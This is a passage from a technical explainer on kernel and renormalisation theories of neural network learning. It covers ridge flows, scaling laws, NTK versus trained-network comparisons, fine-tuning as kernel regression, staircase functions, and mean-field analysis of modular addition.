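The flow should stop at the first mode the learner can learn. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues place this mode where the smallest remaining eigenvalue equals the current ridge divided by P, so the end of the coarse description depends on the amount of data. In the worked spectrum, with P = 100, removing all modes above k gives a ridge of about 1/k, so the flow stops where 1/k² = 1/(100k), at mode 100. The full κ equation puts the half-learned mode at 64. The stopping rule correctly gives a number of learned modes proportional to P, but that number is too high by a factor of about 1.6 because the rule leaves out the part of the budget that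 the kept modes use. Starting from zero ridge also breaks the requirement that each slice be small compared with the ridge, and Howard, Jefferson and colleagues present that case only as a heuristic.

They calculate the average prediction for the coarse modes. Under the Gaussian assumption, this average does not depend on the fine part of the correct function, so they set that part to zero. The fine part does affect how much predictions vary between training sets, but they leave that effect to later work.

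### When the ridge depends on the input

Eigenmodes are uncorrelated by construction, but they need not be independent. If the one-minute ripple were stronger on hot afternoons, readings from those afternoons would be less reliable than the rest. A single ridge could not account for this because it treats all readings as equally noisy.

Non-Gaussian modes are harmless as long as they are independent of the kept ones and do not have heavy tails, a case the derivation does not cover. Their departure from a bell curve then enters only at higher order in the size of a slice, so the effect disappears as the slices get thinner. The trouble comes when the size of a removed mode depends on the coarse modes. To leading order, removing mode q then gives a ridge that varies with the input:

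δ(x) = δ + λ_q · (average of φ_q² over inputs whose coarse modes match those of x)

The average of φ_q² over all inputs is 1, so the average ridge still grows by λ_q. But the learner now gives less weight to examples in regions where the removed pattern tends to be large. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues derived this for weak dependence by keeping the leading correction to a Gaussian distribution. They expect that correction to be small, of order 1/d, for data with a high effective dimension d, because a typical mode is then a sum of many weakly related terms.

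They also worked through an example in which the dependence is complete. The input x is a single Gaussian number, and the kernel has two modes, x and x² − 1, so the coarse mode fully determines the fine one. The correct function is x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both. According to the standard learnability formula, the learner should on average find no slope at all. Removing the mode x² − 1, with eigenvalue λ₂, changes the ridge to δ + λ₂(x² − 1)², so extreme inputs count for less. At the extremes the correct function has the same sign as x, and discounting them tilts the fitted line downwards. The predicted slope is

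−(120 λ₂/δ) · λ₁/(λ₁ + δ/P)

In regressions on many random training sets of 100 examples, with δ = 400, the average prediction was almost flat when λ₂ = 0, and the tilt appeared when λ₂ = 0.1. The effect is tiny, with a slope of at most 0.03 for a function whose typical values are around 11, but it breaks the rule that a removed mode is uniform noise.

### The same ridge from random matrices

The effective ridge also appears in a calculation that removes no modes. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, study linear regression on a long list of features. The learner never has access to the true covariance of the features, meaning the table of how they vary together over all possible inputs. It has only the covariance in its P examples, which is a noisy version. The central result is that, on average, one can put the true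 covariance back into the formulas, provided one also replaces the ridge per example, δ/P, with a larger value:

κ = (δ/P) / (1 − Σᵢ Lᵢ/P)

This is the κ equation rearranged. Atanasov and colleagues call κ a renormalised ridge because sampling noise multiplies the original ridge by a calculable factor. The sum here includes every mode, learned or not, so there is no sharp cutoff.

The calculation shows how a ridge can arise even when none is added. For uncorrelated features of variance 1 and no added ridge, κ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, P, minus 1 when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. With 100 examples, κ is therefore 0 for 50 features and 1 for 200. Atanasov and colleagues see this as the reason why a regression with far more features than examples can fit its data exactly and still generalise. The directions that the data cannot determine regularise its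 estimates of the others.

They also consider a spectrum in three steps, with 10 modes of eigenvalue 1, 100 of eigenvalue 0.01 and 10,000 of eigenvalue 0.00001. When P is near 100, the learner has learned the modes in the top step and is learning those in the middle one. The 10,000 fine modes then act together as a ridge of 0.1, as the flow predicts. Unlearned modes also act as noise. In simulations with noise-free answers, where the finer steps held more of the correct function, the test error rose and fell repeatedly as P grew. Such peaks normally come from fitting noisy answers, but here they came from the unlearned modes.

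It follows that the test error should equal the training error multiplied by the square of κ/(δ/P). For the worked spectrum with a ridge of 0.05, that ratio is about 2, so the test error is about four times the training error. Since κ can be estimated from the training inputs alone, this formula predicts the test error without any test data. Statisticians call this generalised cross-validation. Atanasov and colleagues report that earlier researchers used it to predict accurately how the error falls with more data in kernel regression using a pretrained network's tangent kernel.

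The formulas hold in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow together, and they assume that the features can be replaced with Gaussian ones of the same covariance. For kernels, mathematicians have proved that this replacement is valid in certain cases. The simplest has inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, and an input dimension that grows as a power of P. For these inputs, the coarsest modes completely determine all the finer ones, so full dependence between modes need not invalidate the result in high dimensions. More recent theorems bound the error at finite P under some conditions. Atanasov and colleagues say it is not obvious when the replacement holds for kernels in general, and they cite low-dimensional cases where it fails. They also doubt whether the ridge can always go to zero when there are infinitely many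 modes, as it does in the worked spectrum.

### From a spectrum to a scaling law

A neural scaling law is the observation that a network's error falls as a power of the amount of data, the size of the network or the computing power. For language models, the exponents are below about 0.1 in the studies that Atanasov and colleagues review, so ten times as much text reduces the error by at most about a fifth.

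Kernel regression produces such laws if the kernel's spectrum is already a power law. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−a) and the part of the correct function beyond mode i shrinks as i^(−b), then without a ridge κ falls as P^(−a), the number of learned modes grows in proportion to P, and the remaining error falls as P^(−b). (If b is larger than 2a, the small remaining errors in the coarse modes dominate and the exponent is 2a.) With a fixed ridge large enough to outweigh the contribution of the removed modes, the number of learned modes grows only as P^(1/a), and the error falls as P^(−b/a). Howard, Jefferson and colleagues recover both exponents from their flow when the correct function has the same spectrum as the kernel. In the worked spectrum with vᵢ² = 1/i², a is 2 and b is 1, so ten times more data reduces the error tenfold without a ridge but only about threefold with the fixed ridge.

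The exponent depends only on a and b, not on any other details of the kernel or the data. Physicists call this universality in magnets, where materials made of different atoms share the same exponents. The explanation is only partial because it assumes a power law from the start. Researchers have measured power-law spectra in many datasets, including image datasets, which supports this assumption, but the theory doesn't explain why the data have them. It also keeps the kernel fixed, while a network that learns its own features changes its kernel during training.

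### Adding an interaction between the modes

In October 2025 a group of theorists published a renormalisation framework for networks that depart slightly from the Gaussian limit. They assume power-law spectra from the outset and add to the training loss a small term in the fourth power of the error, with strength U. If Δᵢ is the error in mode i, the new term is proportional to

U · (Σᵢ Δᵢ²)²

so an error in one mode raises the penalty on errors in all the others. The leading finite-width correction to a linear network with one hidden layer has the same algebraic form but the opposite sign, which is the main link to real networks. Getting to this form again requires the modes to behave like independent Gaussian variables. The theorists checked this on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the kernel's eigenvectors together in fours, and the results roughly followed the pattern expected of random vectors.

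Unlike the ridge flow, this framework includes rescaling. After each removal, the theorists stretch the numbering of the remaining modes to fill the original range. In an ordinary field theory, each interaction then has a scaling dimension γ, meaning that its strength grows as ℓ^γ when the range of modes shrinks by a factor of ℓ. The term in U has no single exponent. It links the modes in pairs, and the modes form a discrete list, so some of its effects grow more slowly than others by a factor of ℓ. The theorists replace the scaling dimension with a scaling interval, which for U runs from 2b − 1 to 2b in the simplest case they treat, where b = a. An interaction is relevant if its whole interval is above zero and irrelevant if it is all below zero, so U is relevant.

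The interaction U is relevant, but it matters less as the amount of data P increases. The flow starts at the finest modes and stops at the first learnable one. More data makes finer modes learnable, so the flow is shorter and U grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as P increases, and both approach the Gaussian process, which is the fixed point at the fine end of the flow. That fixed point sets the exponents of the scaling law at large P. The theorists found no counterpart to the non-Gaussian fixed point that governs ordinary magnets at their critical temperature, because the flow equations change with scale.

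The approach to Gaussian behaviour can be extremely slow. In the theorists' numerical work, a is 1.2 and b is 0.3. The slowest-falling part of the error then falls as P^(−1/6), and the slowest-falling correction to it falls as P^(−1/3). Making the correction ten times smaller relative to the error therefore takes a million times more data. They warn that deviations from Gaussian behaviour may be significant at any realistic P.

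They tested the framework on synthetic data with these exponents and U = 0.05, training a linear model by gradient descent with added random noise for 50 million steps. The renormalised theory predicted the error in each mode better than either the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction for U. Its predictions were furthest off in modes near the boundary between learned and unlearned. In another test they trained on 1,000 examples and then on 500. With the same settings, training on 500 examples gave larger errors, but after they changed the ridge and U as the flow equations prescribe, the errors in the shared modes matched those of the larger run (after scaling for the number of examples). The predicted scaling laws have weaker support, because the published curves come from solving the flow equations and not from training at many sizes.

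All of this relies on the equivalent kernel limit, which has a strong ridge and leaves out differences between training sets. Training and test error are identical in that limit, so the framework can describe how error falls with more data, but it has no counterpart to the overfitting factor E₀, which doubled the test error in the worked spectrum.

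## How well do Gaussian limits predict real networks?

A kernel theory of neural networks can fail because it mispredicts kernel regression, or because the trained network does something else. Researchers can now predict kernel regression on images quite accurately. Whether a network behaves like kernel regression depends on the stage of training, the task and the network's initial weights.

### From raw data to a learning curve

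The learnability formula needs the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenmodes on the data, which are usually found by building a large table of similarities and decomposing it numerically. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replaced this step with a formula that uses the directions in which the inputs vary most and the variances γ₁, γ₂, … along them. The eigenmodes are approximately Hermite polynomials in these directions (polynomials adjusted to be uncorrelated on Gaussian data). The eigenvalue of a polynomial of degree ℓ is a constant c_ℓ, which depends on the kernel, times one factor of γᵢ for each power of direction i. For example, the polynomial that is quadratic in direction 1 has eigenvalue c₂γ₁².

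Suppose γ₁ is 0.5, γ₂ is 0.05, and each extra degree divides the constant by 4. Relative to the eigenvalue of the constant function, the eigenvalues are 0.125 for a straight line along direction 1, 0.0156 for a quadratic curve along direction 1, and 0.0125 for a straight line along direction 2. This learner fits the quadratic curve along direction 1 slightly before the straight line along direction 2, so "coarse" does not simply mean "low degree".

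Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. They then tested it on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Together, the formula and the κ equation closely predicted how the test error of kernel regression falls as P grows. The predictions were less accurate on simpler data, such as MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics, whose values are less Gaussian. The paper's title slightly overstates what the method can do, because on real tasks it also needs the labels to measure how much of the correct answer lies in each polynomial.

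These results concern kernel regression, but Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer networks in a setting where the hidden neurons adapt to the task. Each network learned a single polynomial. Polynomials with a larger eigenvalue λ took less time to learn, as the kernel predicts, but the time scaled as 1/√λ rather than the 1/λ of a fixed kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times.

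### The first thousand steps

In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that early in training, a two-layer network makes almost the same predictions as a linear model of its inputs. For some choices of φ, the linear model also needs a term for the input's length. The network's width needs to be only slightly larger than the number of input values, and it can be much smaller than P.

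This is because two random inputs with many independent values are nearly at right angles. The kernel is a smooth function of the angle between inputs, so for such pairs it is approximately linear in the cosine of that angle, and regression with a linear kernel is linear regression.

In one test, a network of width 256 trained on 20,000 synthetic examples with 50 input values each. For about 1,000 steps, its training and test losses were indistinguishable from those of the linear model. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to improve. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks with four hidden layers that learned to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. A convolutional network trained on full-size images matched the linear model for a shorter time. They chose a small learning rate to make the early phase easier to see, and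 their plots run to about 100,000 steps, so the linear phase covers roughly the first 1 per cent. These results support the claim that networks learn the coarsest patterns first, but they do not show how networks learn the rest.

### Where trained networks pull ahead

Fixed kernels nearly match trained networks on MNIST but fall well behind on harder images. A comment under the blog post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* summarises an experiment that compared trained networks with kernel regression, using each network's tangent kernel at its starting weights. The kernel's accuracy was 0.5 per cent lower than the network's on MNIST, 13 per cent lower on CIFAR and 18 per cent lower on a subset of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but did not close it.

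A gap in accuracy at one training-set size P could disappear with more data, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared scaling exponents, which describe how fast the error falls as P grows. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They scaled the network so that it becomes kernel regression at infinite width, and used the same training settings for the kernels.

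| Learner | Scaling exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network's own starting kernel | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the training settings. Its exponent was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher and 0.262 with one ten times lower. Removing momentum, using the full dataset at every step or training to convergence gave values between 0.29 and 0.31. Vyas and colleagues don't claim that every dataset and architecture would show such a gap. But under renormalisation, an exponent is the kind of quantity that should stay the same when details change, so predicting the wrong exponent is a more serious failure than predicting an error that is off by a constant factor.

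Vyas and colleagues also found that some of the advantage comes from the kernel improving with more data. They trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million examples, extracted each network's tangent kernel at the end of training, and used it to fit 500 examples. Kernels from networks trained on more data performed better. With a fixed kernel, extra data can only lower κ and bring finer modes within reach, but in these networks it also improved the kernel. Some theories correct the Gaussian limit by letting the kernel change while higher-order versions of it stay fixed, but Vyas and colleagues found that those change substantially too.

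### How wide is wide enough

The infinite-width theorem implies that a sufficiently wide network must lose this advantage. Vyas and colleagues saw the start of this loss. With 4,000 training images of dogs and horses, the network's error fell as they widened it, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer on a task with 1,000 house-number images, where they could train networks with widths up to 4,096. On the dogs and horses, networks with first-layer widths of 16 and 1,024 still had exponents of about 0.28, well above the kernel's. The equivalence with a kernel requires N to be much larger than P, but in practice N is nearly always much smaller.

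Finite width can also hurt generalisation. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained networks of width N to fit polynomials and found that finite-width effects became important at a training-set size P of order √N, which is only about 32 for a width of 1,000. The random starting weights make a finite network's kernel differ from the infinite-width kernel, which adds an error of about 1/N. On this task the infinite-width error falls as 1/P², so the two errors are equal when P is about √N.

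The square root therefore comes from how quickly the error falls on this task. If the infinite-width error fell only as 1/√P, then by the same argument, the crossover would be at N².

Some of this finite-width error is noise that averaging can remove. For networks whose hidden neurons barely changed, averaging the predictions of 20 networks with different starting weights brought the error close to the infinite-width value. Networks with more feature learning outperformed the infinite-width kernel over a middle range of P, and averaging helped them less there. Atanasov and colleagues reproduced the error of all these networks by kernel regression, using each network's kernel at the end of training. A kernel can therefore describe a network that has learned features, but finding that kernel requires training the network first.

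### Transfer and fine-tuning

People often train a network on one task and then adapt it to another with much less data. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that a network in the Gaussian limit gains almost nothing from this, because its hidden neurons do not adapt to the first task. The formula for kernel regression shows what does carry over. Suppose the network has learned a function f_A on task A and then trains to completion on task B, with inputs X and answers y. The kernel is unchanged, so the network fits whatever f_A gets wrong:

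f_B(x) = f_A(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f_A(X))

If f_A contains an amount aᵢ of mode i and the correct answer to task B contains bᵢ, then after training on B the average prediction misses (1 − Lᵢ)(bᵢ − aᵢ) of that mode. A network that had never seen task A would miss (1 − Lᵢ)bᵢ. Earlier training therefore helps only where the two tasks have similar answers. If task B is task A with the labels swapped, bᵢ = −aᵢ and the missed part doubles, even though the same features would be useful for both. One reader objected in the comments that the starting point can still affect which solution the network reaches on the second task. It can, through aᵢ, but the network is then reusing its answers from task A rather than features.

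Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task, sometimes behaves like kernel regression. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They rephrased each task as filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was" and a missing word to a film review. By their count, kernel regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel solved 12 of the tasks about as well as fine-tuning, and in 8 of them fine-tuning behaved like kernel regression.

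With 16 examples per label, the kernel reached 88.3 per cent accuracy on one set of film reviews, compared with 89.0 per cent for fine-tuning. When classifying questions by type, it reached 56.0 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt for the question task, a single colon, gave the model too little information about the task. Their theory requires a prompt that makes the task resemble pretraining, so that the model needs only a small adjustment.

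The count of eight depends on thresholds set by hand. A straight-line approximation to the model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel had to be below 2. Both thresholds are loose. The second, for example, allows the kernel's entries to change by more than their own size.

Later results are mixed. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the same model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They penalised distance from the starting weights to keep the model close to its linear approximation. On a film-review task, a moderate penalty made the total weight change 7.5 times smaller and hardly affected accuracy (91.2 per cent, against 91.6 without it). But the gap between the model's outputs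 and the linear approximation's shrank by only about 17 per cent, so small weight changes don't guarantee linear behaviour.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured how the kernel changed in two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, during fine-tuning on financial text. The kernel's size changed, which alone would only speed up or slow down training, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. However, the largest eigenvalues dominate cosine similarity. With the earlier 1/i² spectrum, a kernel that kept its first two modes and lost all the others would still have a similarity of 0.991. The result therefore shows that the coarsest modes are stable, but it barely tests the fine ones.

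Wang and colleagues also used the starting kernel to choose extra training examples from a general collection. Training on these and the specialist examples raised Llama3's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points from the specialist examples alone. Randomly chosen extra examples also helped, so choosing them with the kernel accounts for only part of the gain.

These experiments don't show that pretraining is kernel regression. They use the kernel of a pretrained model, which in the Gaussian limit would be the same as the kernel of an untrained one. If the kernel works well because it reflects what the model learned about language, then pretraining must have changed it.

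### A staircase that a fixed kernel cannot climb

Some functions separate fixed kernels from feature learning very sharply. Take inputs of d values, each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct answer

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Each term adds one new variable to the previous term, like a step on a staircase. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues measure this structure by the leap, which is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to introduce new variables as gradually as possible. The staircase has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3.

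Gradient descent can learn the staircase one step at a time. For a hidden neuron φ(w·x) with small starting weights, training changes each weight wⱼ in proportion to the average of y · φ′(w·x) · xⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of φ.

1. At first φ′ is nearly constant. The average of y · xⱼ is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other variable, so only w₁ grows.
2. Once w₁ is large, φ′ depends on x₁. The average of y · x₁ · x₂ is 1, so w₂ starts to grow.
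3. Now φ′ contains a term in x₁x₂, and w₃ grows because the average of y · x₁x₂ · x₃ is 1.

If the correct answer is x₁x₂x₃ alone, every average in the first step is zero, so training has almost nothing to build on. In the Gaussian limit, the later steps fail even for the full staircase because each weight moves too little to change φ′.

The budget argument used for parity also bounds how many examples a fixed kernel needs here. A fully connected network's kernel has the same eigenvalue for every product of three variables. With d = 100 there are 161,700 such products, so learning even half of x₁x₂x₃ takes at least 80,850 examples. With d = 1,000 it takes about 83 million.

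Gradient descent has much less to search through, because each step only has to find one new variable. With 500 examples, the sampling error in each of those averages is about 0.08, compared with a signal of 1. A few hundred examples therefore contain enough information to find the right variable among 100 at every step. A real network would need more, since it starts from random weights and learns all the steps from the same noisy gradients.

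Dmitry and Lauren cite these polynomials in *Mean field sequence* as a case where Gaussian methods need exponentially more data. For a staircase of fixed height, the amount of data the kernel needs grows as a power of d, and it becomes exponential when the height grows in proportion to d.

Gradient descent still learns the staircase from coarse to fine, so the ordering claim holds. But learning x₁ makes x₁x₂ easier to learn, which cannot happen when the eigenvalues are fixed. With 1,000 examples, the ridge flow would remove x₁x₂x₃ as unlearnable noise, although a network that learns features might predict it well. The experiment by Karkada and colleagues could not detect whether learning one term makes another easier to learn, because each network learned one polynomial by itself.

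### Does a regime belong to a network or to a mechanism?

Dmitry and Lauren of Principles of Intelligence reject the question of whether real models are in the Gaussian regime. They argue that regimes are properties of infinitely wide networks, and that a real network contains some mechanisms that behave like a Gaussian process (GP) and others that require mean-field theory, in which neurons learn features. They describe MNIST as "GP-like" and give modular addition as a mean-field example.

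This fits the evidence better than a single label for the whole network. The networks that Hu and colleagues trained followed a linear model at first and then diverged from it. On the staircase function, a network could learn x₁ much as a kernel would but learn x₁x₂x₃ in a completely different way.

Someone could call a mechanism Gaussian whenever a kernel fits it and mean-field whenever one doesn't, and then no experiment could count against the theory. A testable claim has to name the mechanism in advance and predict something about it. Kernel regression gives a convenient prediction because it is linear in the training answers. Suppose we subtract a network's starting output from its predictions, so that they begin at zero, and then train it three times from the same starting weights, on answers y₁, y₂ and y₁ + y₂. Each run uses squared error, the same inputs and the same number of steps.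 If a kernel describes the learning, the predictions after the first two runs add up to the predictions after the third. A network that learns features should fail this test on the staircase, since it would learn x₁x₂x₃ better alongside the lower steps than alone.

Anyone defending the sufficiency claim also has to state how much of the network's performance the Gaussian mechanisms account for. Otherwise a network that only learns the average answer in a kernel-like way would count as a success for the claim.

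In the experiment with the 0.5 per cent gap, "MNIST is GP-like" is accurate for the network's error rate but not for the path its weights took. The weights moved away from the kernel prediction on MNIST too.

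## What changes when a network learns its own features?

Hidden neurons can change without much effect on the error, so a theory that goes beyond the fixed kernel has to identify which changes affect the predictions. In the simplest case, training multiplies the whole kernel by one number. In mean-field theory, training can also raise some of the kernel's eigenvalues relative to others, and neurons can switch abruptly to a new feature.

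### Rescaling the kernel

The Gaussian limit takes the width N to infinity while the number of training examples P stays fixed. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) let both grow at a fixed ratio P/N. They solved the case of deep linear networks, in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs without applying a nonlinear function. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but training it is still a nonlinear problem because its output depends on products of weights from different layers.

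Their method removes one layer of weights at a time, starting nearest the output. For fixed hidden weights, the output is a Gaussian process whose kernel measures how similarly the last hidden layer responds to two inputs. Averaging over the weights into that layer gives an expression of the same form, but with the kernel of the layer below, multiplied by a number. After H hidden layers, only the kernel K of the raw inputs remains, multiplied by u^H. If all weights start with variance 1, u solves

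1 − u = (P/N) · (1 − r/u^H),  with r = yᵀK⁻¹y / P

Li and Sompolinsky call this kernel renormalisation. Like the renormalisation of a magnet, it removes variables and corrects a parameter, but the variables it removes are layers of weights rather than fine patterns in the data.

The number r measures how well the training answers suit the kernel. For answers of a given size, r is small when the answers consist mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues. For answers drawn from the Gaussian process itself, r is about 1. With one hidden layer and as many neurons as examples, the equation gives u = √r, so r = 0.25 halves the kernel and r = 4 doubles it. In the Gaussian limit, P/N is zero and u is always 1.

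With no ridge, the factor cancels out of the average prediction, k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. Only the variance of the predictions changes, in proportion to u^H. Narrower networks therefore do better when r is below 1, and wider ones when r is above 1.

### Tests on deeper networks

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to nonlinear networks with an approximation. In a linear network, the similarities that N random neurons give to the training inputs follow a Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of covariances estimated from N independent Gaussian samples. Along any fixed combination of the inputs, the similarity equals its average value times a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. Baglioni and colleagues assume that nonlinear networks fluctuate in nearly the same way. Each hidden layer then contributes one number qℓ,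 and the kernel becomes QK, where K is the infinite-width kernel and Q is the product of these numbers. They settle at the values that minimise

Σ (qℓ − log qℓ) + (1/N) · [ log det(I + QK/δ) + yᵀ(QK + δI)⁻¹y ]

The sum over layers is smallest when every qℓ is 1, its typical value in a random network. The bracket measures how poorly a Gaussian process with kernel QK explains the answers. The bracket grows with P, so when P is far below N it has little effect and Q stays near 1. Multiplying the kernel by Q changes the average prediction in the same way as dividing the ridge by Q.

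Baglioni and colleagues compared the theory with networks of up to about ten hidden layers, which they sampled mainly by gradient descent with added random noise. Most had 200 neurons per layer and were trained on no more than 500 examples, though one test used 1,000. The tasks were to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and to learn a linear function of synthetic Gaussian inputs. The theory explained 95 to 97 per cent of the difference in test error between the sampled networks and the infinite-width prediction, and about 98 to 99 per cent of the difference in training loss. In some tests, the networks did worse than the infinite-width prediction at one depth and better at another, which a correction proportional to depth could not reproduce.

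The theory failed in two ways in deep networks with 2.5 training examples per neuron. On the synthetic data, its predictions gradually worsened with depth. For one choice of φ, the mismatch in test error reached 5 to 8 per cent. On cars and planes, networks with six or more hidden layers suddenly did much better than predicted. The loss stayed near the predicted level for a long time, in some runs millions of updates, and then dropped. Four sampling algorithms reached the same lower loss. The drop also became more pronounced in larger networks with the same P/N, so small size does not explain it. In these networks the theory correctly describes a long-lived temporary state, but neither it nor the infinite-width theory predicts the final one.

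In convolutional networks, the correction is a matrix that reweights pairs of positions in the image, so it can change the average prediction for individual images. In a fully connected network with one output, the correction multiplies every kernel eigenvalue by the same factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged. With no ridge, each mode is then as learnable as it was under the fixed kernel, so the staircase function is no easier to learn.

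### One neuron and the average of the rest

Mean-field theory starts from a different scaling of the output:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

Changing one weight by 1 now changes the output by only about 1/N. For N neurons to produce an output of about 1, each has to change by about 1, which is as much as its starting size, regardless of the network's width.

The name comes from magnets, where physicists simplify the problem by replacing the influence of all the other spins on one spin with their average. In a very wide network this average hardly fluctuates. Once we know it, the neurons are independent, and a single probability distribution ρ(w) describes the weights of them all. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculate it for networks that train with weight decay and added noise until their statistics stop changing.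 The calculation is a loop:

1. The errors on the training examples are tᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/δ.
2. The errors determine the neurons: ρ(w) ∝ exp( −|w|²/2σ_w² + (σ_a²/2N) · [Σᵢ tᵢ φ(w·xᵢ)]² ).
3. The neurons determine the kernel: K(x, x′) = σ_a² · average of φ(w·x) φ(w·x′) over ρ.
4. The kernel determines the predictions on the training inputs, f = K(K + δI)⁻¹y, and so the errors in step 1.

Here σ_w² and σ_a²/N are the variances of the incoming and outgoing weights before training. The term in square brackets in step 2 measures how strongly a neuron's responses correlate with the network's remaining errors, and a stronger correlation makes the neuron more probable. In the standard scaling, the factor 1/N removes this term as the network widens, leaving the fixed kernel. Mean-field scaling shrinks σ_a² and δ along with 1/N, so the term remains.

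The last step is ordinary kernel regression, but with a kernel that depends on the training targets. This fits the earlier finding that a network's kernel at the end of training can reproduce the network's error. If the loop is right, replacing the neurons with new samples from ρ should leave the predictions almost unchanged. Researchers have tried this experiment.

Rubin and colleagues tested the loop on a function with a linear and a cubic part, z + ε(z³ − 3z), where z is one direction among 150 input dimensions. A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, but networks 700 neurons wide began to learn it from 3,000. The linear part draws some neurons towards z, and their response also contains a cubic part. When the noise fell below about 0.18, the distribution of weights along z gained extra peaks near +1 and −1. Across 200 trained networks, the measured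 distributions moved closer to the predicted ones as the networks and datasets grew.

A network's features can change visibly without changing its average predictions. Baglioni and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 images of cars and planes, in both the standard and mean-field scalings. In a mean-field network of width 4,000, the last hidden layer clearly separated the two classes, yet the infinite-width kernel multiplied by 0.119 predicted the test error well. The mean-field networks had a lower error than the standard ones almost entirely because their predictions varied less.

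### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number m. On a clock, where m = 12, 9 + 5 = 2. Modular addition is the standard task for studying grokking, the delayed generalisation described earlier. Rubin and colleagues analyse it for prime m, using a network with one hidden layer and φ(z) = z². The input has 2m values, all zero except for two ones that mark the numbers being added, r and s. The network has one output for each possible answer.

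In suitable units, the kernel of a random network of this kind gives a pair of numbers similarity 12 to itself, 6 to any other pair that shares its first or second number, and 4 to the rest. So 3 + 4 is as similar to 8 + 9 as it is to 2 + 5, which has the same answer. The kernel's eigenmodes are products of a wave in r and a wave in s. The correct function contains only the m − 1 modes in which both waves have the same nonzero frequency, but the kernel gives the same eigenvalue to all (m − 1)² modes in which both frequencies are nonzero.

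The learnability budget limits this kernel's learnability for the correct function to at most P/(m − 1)² when it is trained on P random entries of the addition table. For m = 401, this bound is almost equal to the fraction of the table in the training set, so the kernel can only memorise.

A trained neuron can do better by using waves as its weights. Suppose its weight for r is cos A and its weight for s is cos B, with A = 2πkr/m and B = 2πks/m for some frequency k. Squaring the sum produces the term

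2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The term cos(A + B) depends only on r + s and does not change when that sum increases by m. The other terms cancel when the network combines many neurons with different phases. The output for a possible answer c can then be a sum of cos(2πk(r + s − c)/m) over many frequencies k, which all reinforce one another only at the correct c. Such periodic weights are called Fourier features.

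To find out when neurons adopt them, Rubin and colleagues calculate the negative logarithm of ρ, which acts as a cost. If a frequency has squared strength Φ in the weights for both numbers, its cost is

m · ( Φ − g a² Φ² + (γ/3) Φ³ ),  with g = 2σ_a² m² / (Nδ²)

Here a is the fraction of the correct function that the average prediction still misses. The Φ term is ordinary weight decay, which discourages any feature. The Φ² term rewards reducing the error. Because this reward grows as Φ², it is smaller than the penalty for a weak feature but can exceed it for a strong one. The full expression can therefore have two minima, one at zero and one at a large Φ, with a barrier between them. The Φ³ term is an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues chose partly because it keeps the frequencies independent. A more natural penalty gave similar results in an approximate calculation.

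As the noise δ falls, g grows and the second valley sinks until it is level with the first. Because of the factor m, even a slight difference in depth would then send every neuron to the lower valley. But as neurons adopt the feature, a falls, which raises the second valley again. The valleys therefore stay level over a range of noise, and the neurons divide between them. Physicists call this a first-order transition. Compressing water vapour produces the same kind of mixture, because each droplet that forms relieves the pressure driving condensation.

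For m = 401 and a width of 1,000, the solution has three phases:

| Noise δ | Weights at a given frequency | Missing fraction a |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.227 | Gaussian, close to zero | about 1 |
| 0.227 to 0.175 | a mixture of near-zero and strong | falls from 1 to 0.7 |
| below 0.175 | almost always strong | below 0.7 |

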